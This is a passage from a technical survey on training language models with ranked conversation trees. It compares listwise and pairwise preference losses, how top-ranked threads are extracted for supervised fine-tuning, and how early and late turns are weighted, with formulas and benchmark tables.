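The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the replies. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lists of replies, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The loss is the same for both, although the order hardly matters in the second list.

Their alternative, LiPO-λ, comes from research on search engines, where the top results matter most. It keeps the pairwise DPO loss but gives each pair a weight:

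$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}(\theta) = -\sum_{i<j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\sigma(u_i-u_j), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here ψ is a reply's quality label between 0 and 1, and τ is its position when the replies are sorted by the model's current scores. The first factor is large when the two replies differ a lot in quality, and the second is large when swapping them would change the top of the list. The method is listwise because a pair's weight depends on where the other siblings rank.

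When only ranks are available, Liu and colleagues label each reply with the share of comparisons it wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. A1, A2 and A3 then get labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. If the model ranks them correctly, the pair A1 over A3 counts 8.6 times as much as A2 over A3, and A1 over A2 counts 3.6 times as much as A2 over A3. If the model ranks them in reverse, A2 over A3 counts more than twice as much as A1 over A2, because the model wrongly puts A3 first.

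Liu and colleagues tested the losses on T5, an older family of Google models. For two of their datasets, they sampled eight replies per prompt and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label them. A larger model, PaLM 2, then judged how often the trained policy's output beat the reply that SFT had used as its target:

| Policy and data | DPO on all pairs | Plackett–Luce DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
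| T5-large, summaries of Reddit posts | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| T5-large, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| T5-XXL, summaries of Reddit posts | 82.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| T5-XXL, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues | 68.8 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| T5-large, OpenAssistant | 25.5 | 23.5 | 27.1 |

In the second and third columns, Plackett–Luce never clearly beats DPO trained on all the pairs, which suggests that the joint likelihood adds little by itself. LiPO-λ, which weights the pairs, did better. Human raters chose its summaries as the best of three 40 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for pairwise DPO and 16 per cent for Plackett–Luce. In a test of different list sizes, most methods gained from having more than two replies, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

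The OpenAssistant row uses the data closest to a human-ranked conversation tree, but it is the weakest evidence. Liu and colleagues kept only English prompts with exactly three ranked replies, which left about 2,600 for training and 155 for validation. The gap between LiPO-λ and pairwise DPO is two or three validation prompts, which is well within chance.

*TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) applied the same weighting to trees of mathematical reasoning, which branch between the steps of a solution, with no user messages in between. Each problem had ten solutions: one correct and one incorrect from an existing dataset, and eight that a model generated by continuing from partway through the correct one. ChatGPT scored each solution from −100 to 100. The first part of the method, Preference List Ranking, has the same formula as LiPO-λ, with labels based on these scores.

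The second part, Adaptive Step Reward, deals with solutions that share their opening steps. DPO's score for a solution is a sum over its steps, so a shared step adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. That leaves a smaller difference for the model to learn from. Liao and colleagues therefore compare two solutions step by step and multiply each difference by one plus the cosine similarity of the two steps, a measure of how close they are in meaning:

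$$\text{margin} = \sum_k \big(1+\cos(e_k^i, e_k^j)\big)\cdot\beta\,\big(s_k^i - s_k^j\big).$$

In this formula, *e* is a numerical representation of a step's meaning and *s* is the step's share of the shift in log-probability. Identical steps still contribute nothing. Unrelated steps count once and nearly identical steps count almost twice, which is a bit odd for a method meant to emphasise the most discriminating steps.

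The full method beat DPO on an average of four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | DPO | TPO | TPO without list ranking | TPO without step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 45.2 | 50.9 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 69.5 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 |

Most of the gain came from list ranking, and the step reward added less than half a point. But DPO learned from sampled pairs while TPO learned from all ten solutions, so some of the gain may come from extra data. LiPO's comparison is fairer in this respect because its pairwise baseline used every pair. TPO also reduced performance outside mathematics. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 75.0 to 65.9 after TPO and to 68.3 after DPO.

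### What splitting a ranking costs

Statisticians call the splitting of rankings into pairs "rank breaking". Yamashita and colleagues prove that under Plackett–Luce, the chance of one reply ranking above another depends only on their two scores. Fitting Bradley–Terry to all the pairs from complete rankings therefore recovers the right scores, given enough data, even though it falsely assumes that the pairs are independent.

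Using only some of the pairs can break this guarantee. Suppose annotators produce unlimited rankings of A1, A2 and A3 from true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Fitting only the pairs with adjacent ranks gives score gaps of about 0.76 and 0.84 instead of 1 each, because whether two replies are adjacent depends on the outcome of the ranking, which skews the sample. Keeping only the pair of best and worst replies makes the gaps too large. A1 comes first in 95 per cent of the rankings where it and A3 take the two end places, but it beats A3 in only 88 per cent of all rankings. Pairing the winner with every other reply has no such bias under the model.

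In 2016, Ashish Khetan and Sewoong Oh showed in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that weighting all pairs from partial rankings equally can give wrong estimates, even with unlimited data, and that suitable unequal weights correct this.

Splitting rankings into pairs also loses precision. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, with large samples, fitting the whole ranking is statistically more efficient than fitting its pairs. For equally good replies, the standard formula for the variance of an estimate shows that splitting into all pairs loses about 4 per cent of the information in a ranking of three, 8 per cent in a ranking of five and 12.5 per cent in a ranking of nine. At U1, then, about 104 rankings split into pairs would give as much information as 100 fitted whole.

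Later theory doesn't settle the choice either. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency under Plackett–Luce if the items are informative enough. Yet their rank-breaking method ran faster and performed better in practice than the Plackett–Luce method on the same ranking data.

Katkuri and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated robots. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images by how close a robot arm was to finishing its task. One reward model learned from the whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, and another learned from all the pairs in rankings of the same size. Across three tasks and three ranking sizes, Plackett–Luce had the higher success rate in three of the nine comparisons. Its biggest lead was on pressing a button with rankings of five, where it succeeded 26 per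 cent of the time against 7 per cent for pairs. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only five runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it makes a large, general advantage for either loss unlikely.

### Noisy rankings

A wrong ranking can do a lot of damage to a confident model. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett–Luce loss is 0.72 for the order A1, A2, A3 and 3.72 for the reverse. Wu and colleagues prepare for such errors by assuming that some fraction ρ of each ranking label could be wrong in the worst possible way:

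$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed order}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{orders}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst possible order always runs from the model's lowest score to its highest, so a single sort finds it without checking every order, even for a long list. With ρ at 0.1, the loss for the correct order in the example rises from 0.72 to 1.02. The added term grows as the model spreads its scores apart, which limits how confident the model can become from one ranking.

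With two replies, the robust loss equals the soft-label loss with *q* = 1 − ρ once the model's scores put the pair in the observed order. At ρ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 2.2. A developer has to guess ρ, whereas *q* can reflect actual votes.

Wu and colleagues found in experiments that the correction roughly preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with corrupted ones, especially when the errors were severe and near the top of the ranking. It also made larger candidate lists more reliable when a reward model ranked them. Their convergence guarantees assume a policy much simpler than a neural network, so the experiments are the better reason to use the correction.

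Near-certain preferences cause a different problem, because a small change in one can greatly change a model's other predictions. Suppose A1 and A3 each beat A2 with a probability of 0.99. Bradley–Terry then gives A1 a 50 per cent chance of beating A3. If A1's probability of beating A2 rises to 0.999, its predicted chance of beating A3 rises to 91 per cent, even though nobody has compared the two. Katkuri and colleagues report a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley–Terry, though both become fragile.

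### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

A more basic objection is to the assumption, made at every choice in the Plackett–Luce product, that the ratio between the chances of picking two replies doesn't depend on which other replies are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences about text violate it.

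Their example is a model that guesses someone's favourite pet. Half the population likes dogs and half likes cats, so people offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly, and the two answers get equal scores. If "feline" is added with the same score, the formula gives each answer a third. The share choosing "dog" therefore falls from a half to a third because of a synonym for "cat". Real dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between the other two.

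The same error occurs in reverse during training, when scores are fitted to people's choices. If 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of reply and a node has two versions of it, an even split gives each version 30 per cent of first choices. The single reply of the other kind gets 40 per cent, and so the highest score. Models that are better at producing what most people want generate more of these near-duplicates, which split the vote further.

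Xu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Two training sets of 800 queries each had one GPT-3.5 answer per query, along with one GPT-4 answer in the first set and three in the second. In both sets, the annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model trained on two answers per query picked the preferred reply in about 70 per cent of test pairs. The model trained on four did so in less than 50 per cent and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

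GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with a prompt that asked for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one otherwise. More importantly for conversation trees, it chose only a favourite and didn't rank the rest, so the experiment doesn't test a loss on full rankings, which also record the order of the losing replies.

A small calculation shows how much that matters. Take one concise reply and three interchangeable informative ones. People who like concise replies put that one first, everyone else puts it last, and all of them order the other three at random. With unlimited data, the concise reply's score relative to an informative one would be:

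| Data and loss | 30% prefer concise | 55% prefer concise |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only, one choice from four | +0.25 | +1.30 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | −1.37 | −0.19 |
| Full ranking, all pairs | −0.85 | +0.20 |

The score should be negative in the first case and positive in the second. Using only favourites reproduces the failure Xu and colleagues describe in the first case. Using full rankings fixes that case, but Plackett–Luce then gets the second one wrong. A reply in last place has lost three successive choices, while one in first place has won only one, so the people who dislike the concise reply have more influence than those who like it. In this set-up, Plackett–Luce would reverse any majority for the concise reply smaller than about 59 per cent.

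Splitting the full rankings into all pairs gives the right sign both times, and the scores match the actual majorities. Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices to pairs as a possible remedy, but the pairs have to come from full rankings. Pairing the favourite with each of the other three replies gives +0.25 and +1.30, the same as the first row, so this rule has the same weakness, although it looked harmless under Plackett–Luce.

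Using all pairs doesn't fully solve the problem. In the earlier example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adding a third sibling reversed the order that DPO learned from pairs, because people differed in how strongly they felt. Pairs from the full ranking are still the safer choice when siblings are likely to be near-copies, as when one model samples them all. Removing duplicates before ranking would help with either loss.

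### Nodes with two replies

In the example tree, only U1 has three replies. U2, U3 and U4 have two each, so a listwise loss adds nothing there. Plackett–Luce is identical to DPO for two replies. When only ranks are available, the LiPO-λ weight is the same for every two-reply node, so in a dataset of such nodes it only rescales the loss. A listwise loss also can't pool B1 and B2 with C1 and C2, for the same reason that DPO can't pair B1 with C1.

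A listwise loss has no advantage over a pairwise one on the late OpenAssistant trees, which have at most two replies per message, or on any chat in which the annotator sees two options per turn. To get more from a listwise loss, developers have to collect or sample more replies at each node. The choice of loss still matters little with three replies, and ranking eight or nine takes an annotator much longer.

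## Extracting top-ranked threads for supervised fine-tuning

Unlike preference losses, which need at least two replies to compare, SFT needs only conversations worth imitating. The simplest way to get one from a tree is to follow the best-ranked reply at every turn.

### The procedure

1. Start at the opening message.
2. Take the best-ranked assistant reply to the current message. If there is only one reply, take it.
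3. If users wrote several follow-ups to that reply, choose one by a fixed rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you reach a leaf. If the leaf is a user message, remove it, because nothing in the tree answers it.
5. Train on the thread, with the loss on the assistant's tokens only.

On the example tree, this gives the thread U1, A1, U2, B1, U4, D1, which includes three of the nine assistant replies. It leaves out A2, A3, B2 and D2, along with C1 and C2, which are below A2.

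Step 3 needs its own rule because Kilcher and colleagues' trees rank only assistant messages. The rule rarely matters for their later trees, for which they collected only one user follow-up per reply. For other trees, a developer could choose a follow-up at random with a fixed seed, choose the one with the best quality label, or keep each follow-up as a separate thread. Choosing the follow-up with the longest conversation below it is riskier, since users may have kept asking because the earlier answer was poor.

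Step 2 can also cut a thread short. If annotators had ranked A3 first, the thread would contain only U1 and A3, because nobody continued from A3. A developer could instead take the highest-ranked reply that has a continuation, which gives a longer thread with a lower-ranked first answer. The problem doesn't arise when annotators chat with a model and continue from the reply they prefer, because the top-ranked thread is then the conversation they had.

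For step 5, let *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>T</sub> be the tokens of the thread, and let *m*<sub>t</sub> be 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{thread}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

This applies the earlier SFT loss to three examples in one pass: A1 after U1, B1 after U2 and D1 after U4, each with its full history, including the user's messages, as context. The mask should include the token that ends each assistant reply, or the model gets no training in when to stop.

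### Keeping more of the tree

Developers who find three replies out of nine wasteful can loosen step 2:

| Rule | Threads from the example tree | Assistant replies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply at each node | 1 | 3 |
| Best two replies at each node | 5 | 8 |
| Every thread | 6 | 9 |
| Weighted random walk | 1 per walk | 1 to 3 per walk |

Keeping the best two replies to each message removes only A3. If no message in a tree has more than two replies, as under OpenAssistant's late settings, this rule keeps every thread and the ranking has no effect.

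NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* (2025) is designed to keep every thread. The code follows each branch of an OpenAssistant tree to its leaf, regardless of rank, and drops only opening messages that have no reply. It splits the training and validation data by tree. Because the code keeps every branch, early replies appear in several threads and the model trains on them more often, which the next section discusses.

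A random walk is a compromise. Forgather's *OpenAssistant Dataset*, the documentation for a training framework, describes a generator that walks down a tree and picks each next message with a probability that depends on its quality score. The scores come from volunteers' quality labels, so they can disagree with the ranks. A message without a score gets the median. The generator uses a softmax, whose standard form is

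$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(q_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(q_j/T)},$$

where *q* is the quality score and *T* is a temperature. Lower temperatures favour the best message more strongly.

The temperature matters a lot when scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the better reply leads by 0.2 at U2 and U4. At a temperature of 1, Forgather's default, the walk picks A1 only 41 per cent of the time and follows the whole top-ranked thread 12 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a uniformly random walk. At a temperature of 0.1, it follows the whole top-ranked thread 68 per cent of the time. The default is therefore closer to sampling every thread than to extracting the best one, unless the developer also filters out low-scoring messages.

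The mask also lets a developer use C1, the best reply to U3, which the top-ranked thread leaves out. The developer can train on the thread U1, A2, U3, C1 and compute the loss on C1 alone, with A2 only as context. Doing this for every comparison node keeps A1, B1, C1 and D1 as training targets. It also trains the model to answer well after a mediocre reply, which it will have to do in use, without training it to imitate that reply.

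### Guanaco and the OpenAssistant exports

The best-known use of top-ranked threads is Guanaco, a family of chat models from 2023. *QLORA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, introduced a way to fine-tune large models with much less memory. To demonstrate it, they trained Guanaco from Meta's LLaMA models, keeping only the top reply at each level of OpenAssistant's trees, which left 9,209 examples.

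The public version of the data, *openassistant-guanaco*, which timdettmers posted, is a little larger, with 9,846 training threads and 518 test threads. The total of 10,364 is exactly the number of trees in the cleaned file that OpenAssistant released in April 2023, so the set almost certainly holds one thread per tree. It is unclear why the paper's count is lower.

OpenAssistant published its own export in the same style in August 2023, with 12,947 training threads and 680 validation threads. The total of 13,627 is again consistent with one thread per tree, since the project's final release a few months later had 13,854 finished trees.

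With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest version of Guanaco reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of chat prompts. This was a very good result for an open model at the time. Dettmers and colleagues also found that about 9,000 OpenAssistant threads produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of language tasks with instructions. They took this as evidence that data quality matters far more than dataset size.

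That result is only weak evidence that ranking helps, though, because FLAN v2 differs from OpenAssistant in almost every way. A random thread from each OpenAssistant tree might also have beaten FLAN v2. Dettmers and colleagues themselves warned that the chatbot benchmarks of the day were not trustworthy.

Guanaco also departed from step 5 by including the user's messages in its training loss. Its developers tested this choice on four other instruction datasets with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the responses alone gave an average of 38.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 37.5 per cent for training on the instructions as well. They didn't measure the effect on chat quality, so the main reason for masking user messages in conversations is still that the model is meant to write only the responses.

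### The Falcon comparison

OpenAssistant trained two versions of Falcon-40B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. One learned only from top-ranked threads, and the other learned from a mixture of OpenAssistant threads and other instruction data. Kilcher and colleagues report four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Top-ranked threads | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, average of seven tests | 74.04 | 74.40 |
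| Vicuna Elo, a chat rating with language models as judges | 1192 | 1053 |
| OpenAI Evals, a varied set of tasks | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The top-thread model leads the mixture by 139 Elo points in chat, which under the usual formula means it would win about 69 per cent of direct comparisons. The mixture is ahead on the other three tests, though only barely on language understanding. The chat rating needs some caution, because the top-thread model also rates above ChatGPT, which scored 1110 in chat but 0.87 on OpenAI Evals and 0.72 on HumanEval.

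It is tempting to read the Elo gap as the benefit of choosing the best replies. The training settings rule that out. They come from two model cards, OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model* and OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT MIX Model*:

| Setting | Top-ranked threads | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Replies kept at each node | Best one | Best two |
| Date of the OpenAssistant data | 6 May 2023 | 2 June 2023 |
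| OpenAssistant examples | About 10,750 | 29,899 |
| Examples from other datasets | None | 58,508 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| Passes over the data | About 7.5 | About 2 |

The first model's example count is its 560 training steps times its batch size of 144, divided by its 7.5 passes over the data. The second model made two passes if its batch size was also 144.

Two-thirds of the mixture comes from outside OpenAssistant, including 9,510 programming examples and 8,351 on school mathematics. The programming examples alone could explain the HumanEval result. The chat result could come from the choice of replies, the extra passes, or the absence of other datasets with a different style. Even without the other datasets, the comparison would be between using the best reply and using the best two, which yields almost three times as many examples.

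A fair test of the ranking would train two models from the same export with the same settings, one on the top-ranked thread of each tree and the other on a random thread of about the same length. Any difference between the models would then come from the ranking.

### The best reply at each step

Following the top-ranked reply at every node is a greedy search, which takes the best-looking step each time and never backtracks. Suppose A1 confidently answers what U1 seems to ask, A2 asks a clarifying question, and annotators prefer A1. But A1 has misread the user, and the conversation needs B1 and D1 to repair the misunderstanding, while C1 solves the problem right after the clarification. The thread through A2 and C1 is the better one to imitate, but the procedure excludes it by choosing A1 at the first node.

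The mistake isn't visible in the ranks, because no annotator compared the two conversations as wholes. If annotators always continue from the preferred reply, the better conversation is never created.

Work on reasoning can avoid this problem because a reasoning problem has an end point from which a search can look back. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) used trees in which each branch is a candidate next step in solving a problem. At every step, the model wrote ten candidates and judged several times whether each was likely to help. The search kept the five with the best average scores, continued from all of them, and selected its final path only after reaching an answer, so that path could start with a second-best step.

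For training, a step on the final path is labeled as preferred over its siblings, even if one of them scored higher at the time. In one illustration, a step that scored 23 is preferred and its sibling that scored 32 is rejected.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the rejected steps: only the lowest-scoring sibling, any sibling that scored below the preferred step, or every sibling off the path. The results hardly differed, and they concluded that the final path is a better guide than the scores along the way. But the preferred step came from the final path in all three versions, so a direct comparison of the two kinds of label would also require training a model to prefer the highest-scoring step at each point.

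For conversations, the equivalent would be carrying several threads forward and choosing between them at the end. That requires a score for whole conversations, and the later discussion of continuation value covers ways to get one.

### What the rejected siblings can teach

The other fault is that SFT does not use rejected replies. If D1 and D2 share most of their wording, training on D1 may even make D2 more likely.

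*Chain of Preference Optimization* has a useful test of how much this costs. One set of models learned by SFT from the final paths alone. Another set learned from the same searches with DPO, using pairs of a step on the path and a sibling that branched off at the same point. These are average accuracies over seven datasets of question answering, fact checking and arithmetic, with the full tree search of the untrained model for comparison:

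| Model | SFT on the best paths | DPO with rejected siblings | Tree search at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 43.1 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 49.1 | 47.8 |

Using the rejected steps added two to three points. Much of Mistral's average gain comes from arithmetic, where SFT reached 59.0 per cent and DPO 69.3, but the gain on the other six datasets is still about two points. The trained models also came close to the tree search, or beat it, while answering more than 50 times faster.

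Zhang and colleagues then added rejected siblings gradually, training with DPO on the steps that had a rejected partner and with SFT on the rest. Accuracy rose as the share of pairs grew. This is fairly direct evidence that the siblings help, though the loss changes along with the data. The test used LLaMA2-7B on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so small differences in accuracy mean little. When the training data came from fewer than 80 questions, the model did worse than with no training at all.

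When Zhang and colleagues paired whole paths instead of single steps, the model did worse than with plain SFT. Steps that two paths share cancel in the DPO loss, as in the reasoning trees of Liao and colleagues. On Bamboogle, these shared steps made up 28 per cent of the text. Pairing at every step avoids this because a shared step is still compared with its siblings.

In the example tree, the top-ranked thread gives the pairs A1 over A2, A1 over A3, B1 over B2 and D1 over D2. If the developer instead pairs the whole D1 thread with the whole D2 thread, the model can learn only D1 over D2. If the developer pairs the D1 thread with the thread through A2 and C1, the loss mixes several turns that answer different user messages.

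Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, found larger gains in tool use. Their trees came from ToolBench, a dataset in which ChatGPT worked on tasks by calling online services. When a line of attack failed, it backed up to an earlier point and tried another call. An earlier model, ToolLLaMA, had learned by SFT from the successful paths and ignored the failures. Chen and colleagues trained on successful paths first, then used DPO on pairs of calls at each point where a failed branch left the successful path. They named the result TP-LLaMA and repeated the recipe with three other base models:

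| Base model | Pass rate, SFT | Pass rate, SFT then DPO | Win rate, SFT | Win rate, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 53% | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57% | 65% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma-7B | 47% | 65% | 58% | 64% |

The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model submitted a final answer that contained no apology or similar phrase. The win rate is how often ChatGPT preferred the model's solution to a reference solution. TP-LLaMA also needed fewer steps to search for an answer, averaging 22.6 instead of 32.1, which suggests that it reached fewer dead ends.

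The pass rate probably overstates the improvement. A confident wrong answer counts as a pass, and many failed branches in ToolBench end with the model giving up, so training against them may partly teach the model to submit an answer even when it is wrong. The win rate rose by only two to six points. Chen and colleagues matched the two models' SFT data, but they then also trained the second on 8,202 pairs. Another round of SFT on the preferred calls alone would have shown how much of the gain depended on the rejected ones.

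Research on reasoning still compares continuations from a shared point. *SteadyThought* (2026) does this for models that abandon a promising line of thought. Its pairs start right after the promising thought, and the rejected continuation is the string of wasted thoughts that followed. In dialogue, the synthetic conversations of *DiscoverLLM* could supply both a top-ranked thread and the pairs along it.

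These findings support running SFT on the top-ranked threads of a conversation tree, then applying a preference loss to the sibling replies. The benefit of the second stage is harder to predict for conversations than for tool calls. A rejected call in ToolBench led to a dead end, whereas B2 may be a good answer that annotators liked slightly less than B1. In that case, lowering B2's probability could do harm. If the vote counts are still available, a developer could follow *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* by using both replies for SFT where the vote was close and applying the preference loss only where it was clear.

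## How much weight early and late turns receive

When NVIDIA's code splits an OpenAssistant tree into threads, an early reply enters the training data once for every leaf below it. The reply's weight is therefore a result of the tree's shape, not a deliberate choice, and the same thing happens to preference pairs.

### Weights that come from the tree's shape

The example tree gives six pairs, and three of them come from U1, the only message with three replies. Summing the losses of all six pairs therefore gives U1 half the total weight. Averaging the losses at each message first, as InstructGPT's loss does, gives a quarter to each of the four messages that have pairs.

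The tree also has six leaves, and so six threads. A1 appears in three of them, A2 and B1 in two each, and the other six replies in one each. If turn 1 means the replies to U1, turn 2 the replies to U2 and U3, and turn 3 the replies to U4, the turns get these shares of the weight (for threads and single replies, this assumes replies of equal length):

| Way of counting | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
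|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Every comparison node once | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Every thread once | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| Every reply once | 33% | 44% | 22% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Training*, derive the general rule for threads. Let *K* be the number of threads, ℓ<sub>i</sub> the loss on token *i*, and *g*<sub>i</sub> the number of threads that pass through that token. Then

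$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{thread }k}\ell_i \;=\; \sum_i \frac{g_i}{K}\,\ell_i .$$

Each token's weight is the share of threads that contain it. In the example, that is 1/2 for A1, 1/3 for A2 and B1, and 1/6 for the rest. Two of A1's three threads end in the rejected replies B2 and D2. Because the weight doesn't depend on reply quality, collecting more bad replies late in a conversation that includes A1 would raise A1's weight further.

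In SFT, these counts change how often the model learns to give each reply, because the probabilities of all replies to the same message must sum to one. A model that fitted all six threads perfectly would answer U1 with A1 half the time, A2 a third of the time and A3 a sixth of the time. If every reply were counted once, the model would give each one a third of the time.

Node weights in a pairwise loss matter because all histories share the same parameters and training stops long before the model fits them all. If the model could fit each history separately, changing a node's weight would not change the solution at that node.

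Averaging can also give replies unequal weights. Suppose all replies have the same length, and a developer averages the loss within each thread before averaging over threads. A3, the worst reply to U1, is alone in its thread and gets a sixth of the total weight. D1, the best reply to U4, shares its thread with A1 and B1 and gets an eighteenth, a third as much as A3.

Splitting a large batch into microbatches that fit in memory can cause a similar distortion. If the training code averages the loss within each microbatch and then averages the results, a token in a microbatch of 100 tokens counts three times as much as one in a microbatch of 300. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* describes a fix in which the code first counts the valid tokens in the whole batch, or the valid sequences if the loss applies to whole sequences. It then divides every microbatch's loss by that count and adds up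 the results.

### MultiTalk's remedy

*MultiTalk* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) faced an extreme version of the problem. Its dataset has 120 trees of fictional dialogue, each up to six turns deep. At each turn, an annotator wrote ten possible replies, and the conversation continued from three of them, chosen at random. Each message in a tree, together with the whole path leading to it, became one training example.

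A full tree of this kind has 3,640 messages: 10 at turn 1, then 30, 90, 270, 810 and 2,430 at turns 2 through 6. The real trees average 2,673 messages, so some must be incomplete. In a full tree, each turn-1 message that the conversation continued from has 1,210 messages below it and would appear in 1,211 training examples, while a turn-6 message would appear in one.

Dou and colleagues computed the loss only on the final message of each example, keeping the earlier messages as context, to avoid biasing the model towards messages near the top of the tree. Every message then counts once, so each distinct token in the tree has a weight of one.

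In a full tree with messages of equal length, a loss on the whole path would give turn 1 about 18 per cent of the weight and turn 6 about 12 per cent. The early turns would not dominate as a group. The problem is that three messages would hold almost all of turn 1's share. The remedy, computing the loss on the final message only, cuts turn 1's share to 0.3 per cent and raises turn 6's to 67 per cent.

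It is unknown whether this rule helped. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's perplexity on the test dialogues from 42 to 13 (lower is better). But Dou and colleagues did not report results for a model trained with the loss on whole paths, so the improvement may have come from fine-tuning alone.

The rule also depends on every message being the last one in some example. If a conversation has no branches, a developer who trains only on the last reply does not train on any of the earlier ones. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes 2024 work that computed the loss over all turns instead of only the last and got more coherent output and more efficient training. This finding is compatible with the rule, since both aim to train on every reply.

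### Equal weight per node, tree or token

A developer who wants equal weights still has to decide what should be equal. Suppose the training set contains the example tree and one small tree, a single question with two ranked answers:

| Rule | U1 | U2, U3 and U4, each | The small tree's only node | All first turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per pair | 43% | 14% | 14% | 57% |
| Equal weight per node | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
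| Equal weight per tree, then per node | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

Giving each tree equal weight stops one huge tree from dominating, but it favours first turns when short trees are common, because short trees contain only first turns. Giving each token equal weight favours long replies instead. For OpenAssistant's late trees, where each message has at most two replies, weighting by pair and weighting by node are equivalent.

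Other methods set weights by turn for reasons other than position itself. *Keep the General, Inject the Specific* (2025) fine-tunes models on three-turn dialogues in which each turn has its own purpose, such as preserving general ability or teaching new facts, and weights each turn's loss by a separate constant. *ReSURE* (2025) adjusts weights during training. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the loss at each dialogue depth and uses them to limit the influence of unreliable examples. Separate statistics for each depth make sense because a loss that is unusually high for a first reply may be normal for a fifth.

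### Discounting later turns

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DMPO, the best-known method that deliberately weights turns differently. DMPO compares whole trajectories, meaning an agent's complete attempts at a task, with several actions and the environment's response to each. A conversation has the same form, with replies as the actions and the user as the environment.

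Comparing whole conversations brings back the *Z*(*x*) problem from DPO. Two conversations may start from the same message, but their histories differ after the first reply, so their *Z* terms differ and no longer cancel. Shi and colleagues get around this in three steps.

They begin by changing what the policy must stay close to. Ordinary DPO limits how far the policy's replies to each history can move from the reference model's. DMPO limits the change in the occupancy measure *d*(*x*, *y*), which describes how often a policy reaches history *x* and then gives reply *y*, with turn *t* discounted by γ<sup>t</sup>. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and *t* starts at 0. The best solution has the same form as in DPO,

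$$d^{*}(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

but *Z* is now one constant for all histories.

A longer conversation would still contain more copies of log *Z* than a shorter one. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors. Each side then contains exactly one log *Z*, so the two cancel.

The last step turns occupancies back into replies. The chance of reaching turn *t* is a product of the probabilities of all the replies so far and all the user's messages. The user's part is the same for the policy and the reference model, so it cancels, leaving the sum of the replies' shifts up to turn *t*. The first reply's shift is therefore in the term for every turn, and the last reply's shift is in only one. Collecting the terms for a conversation with *T* replies gives each reply the weight

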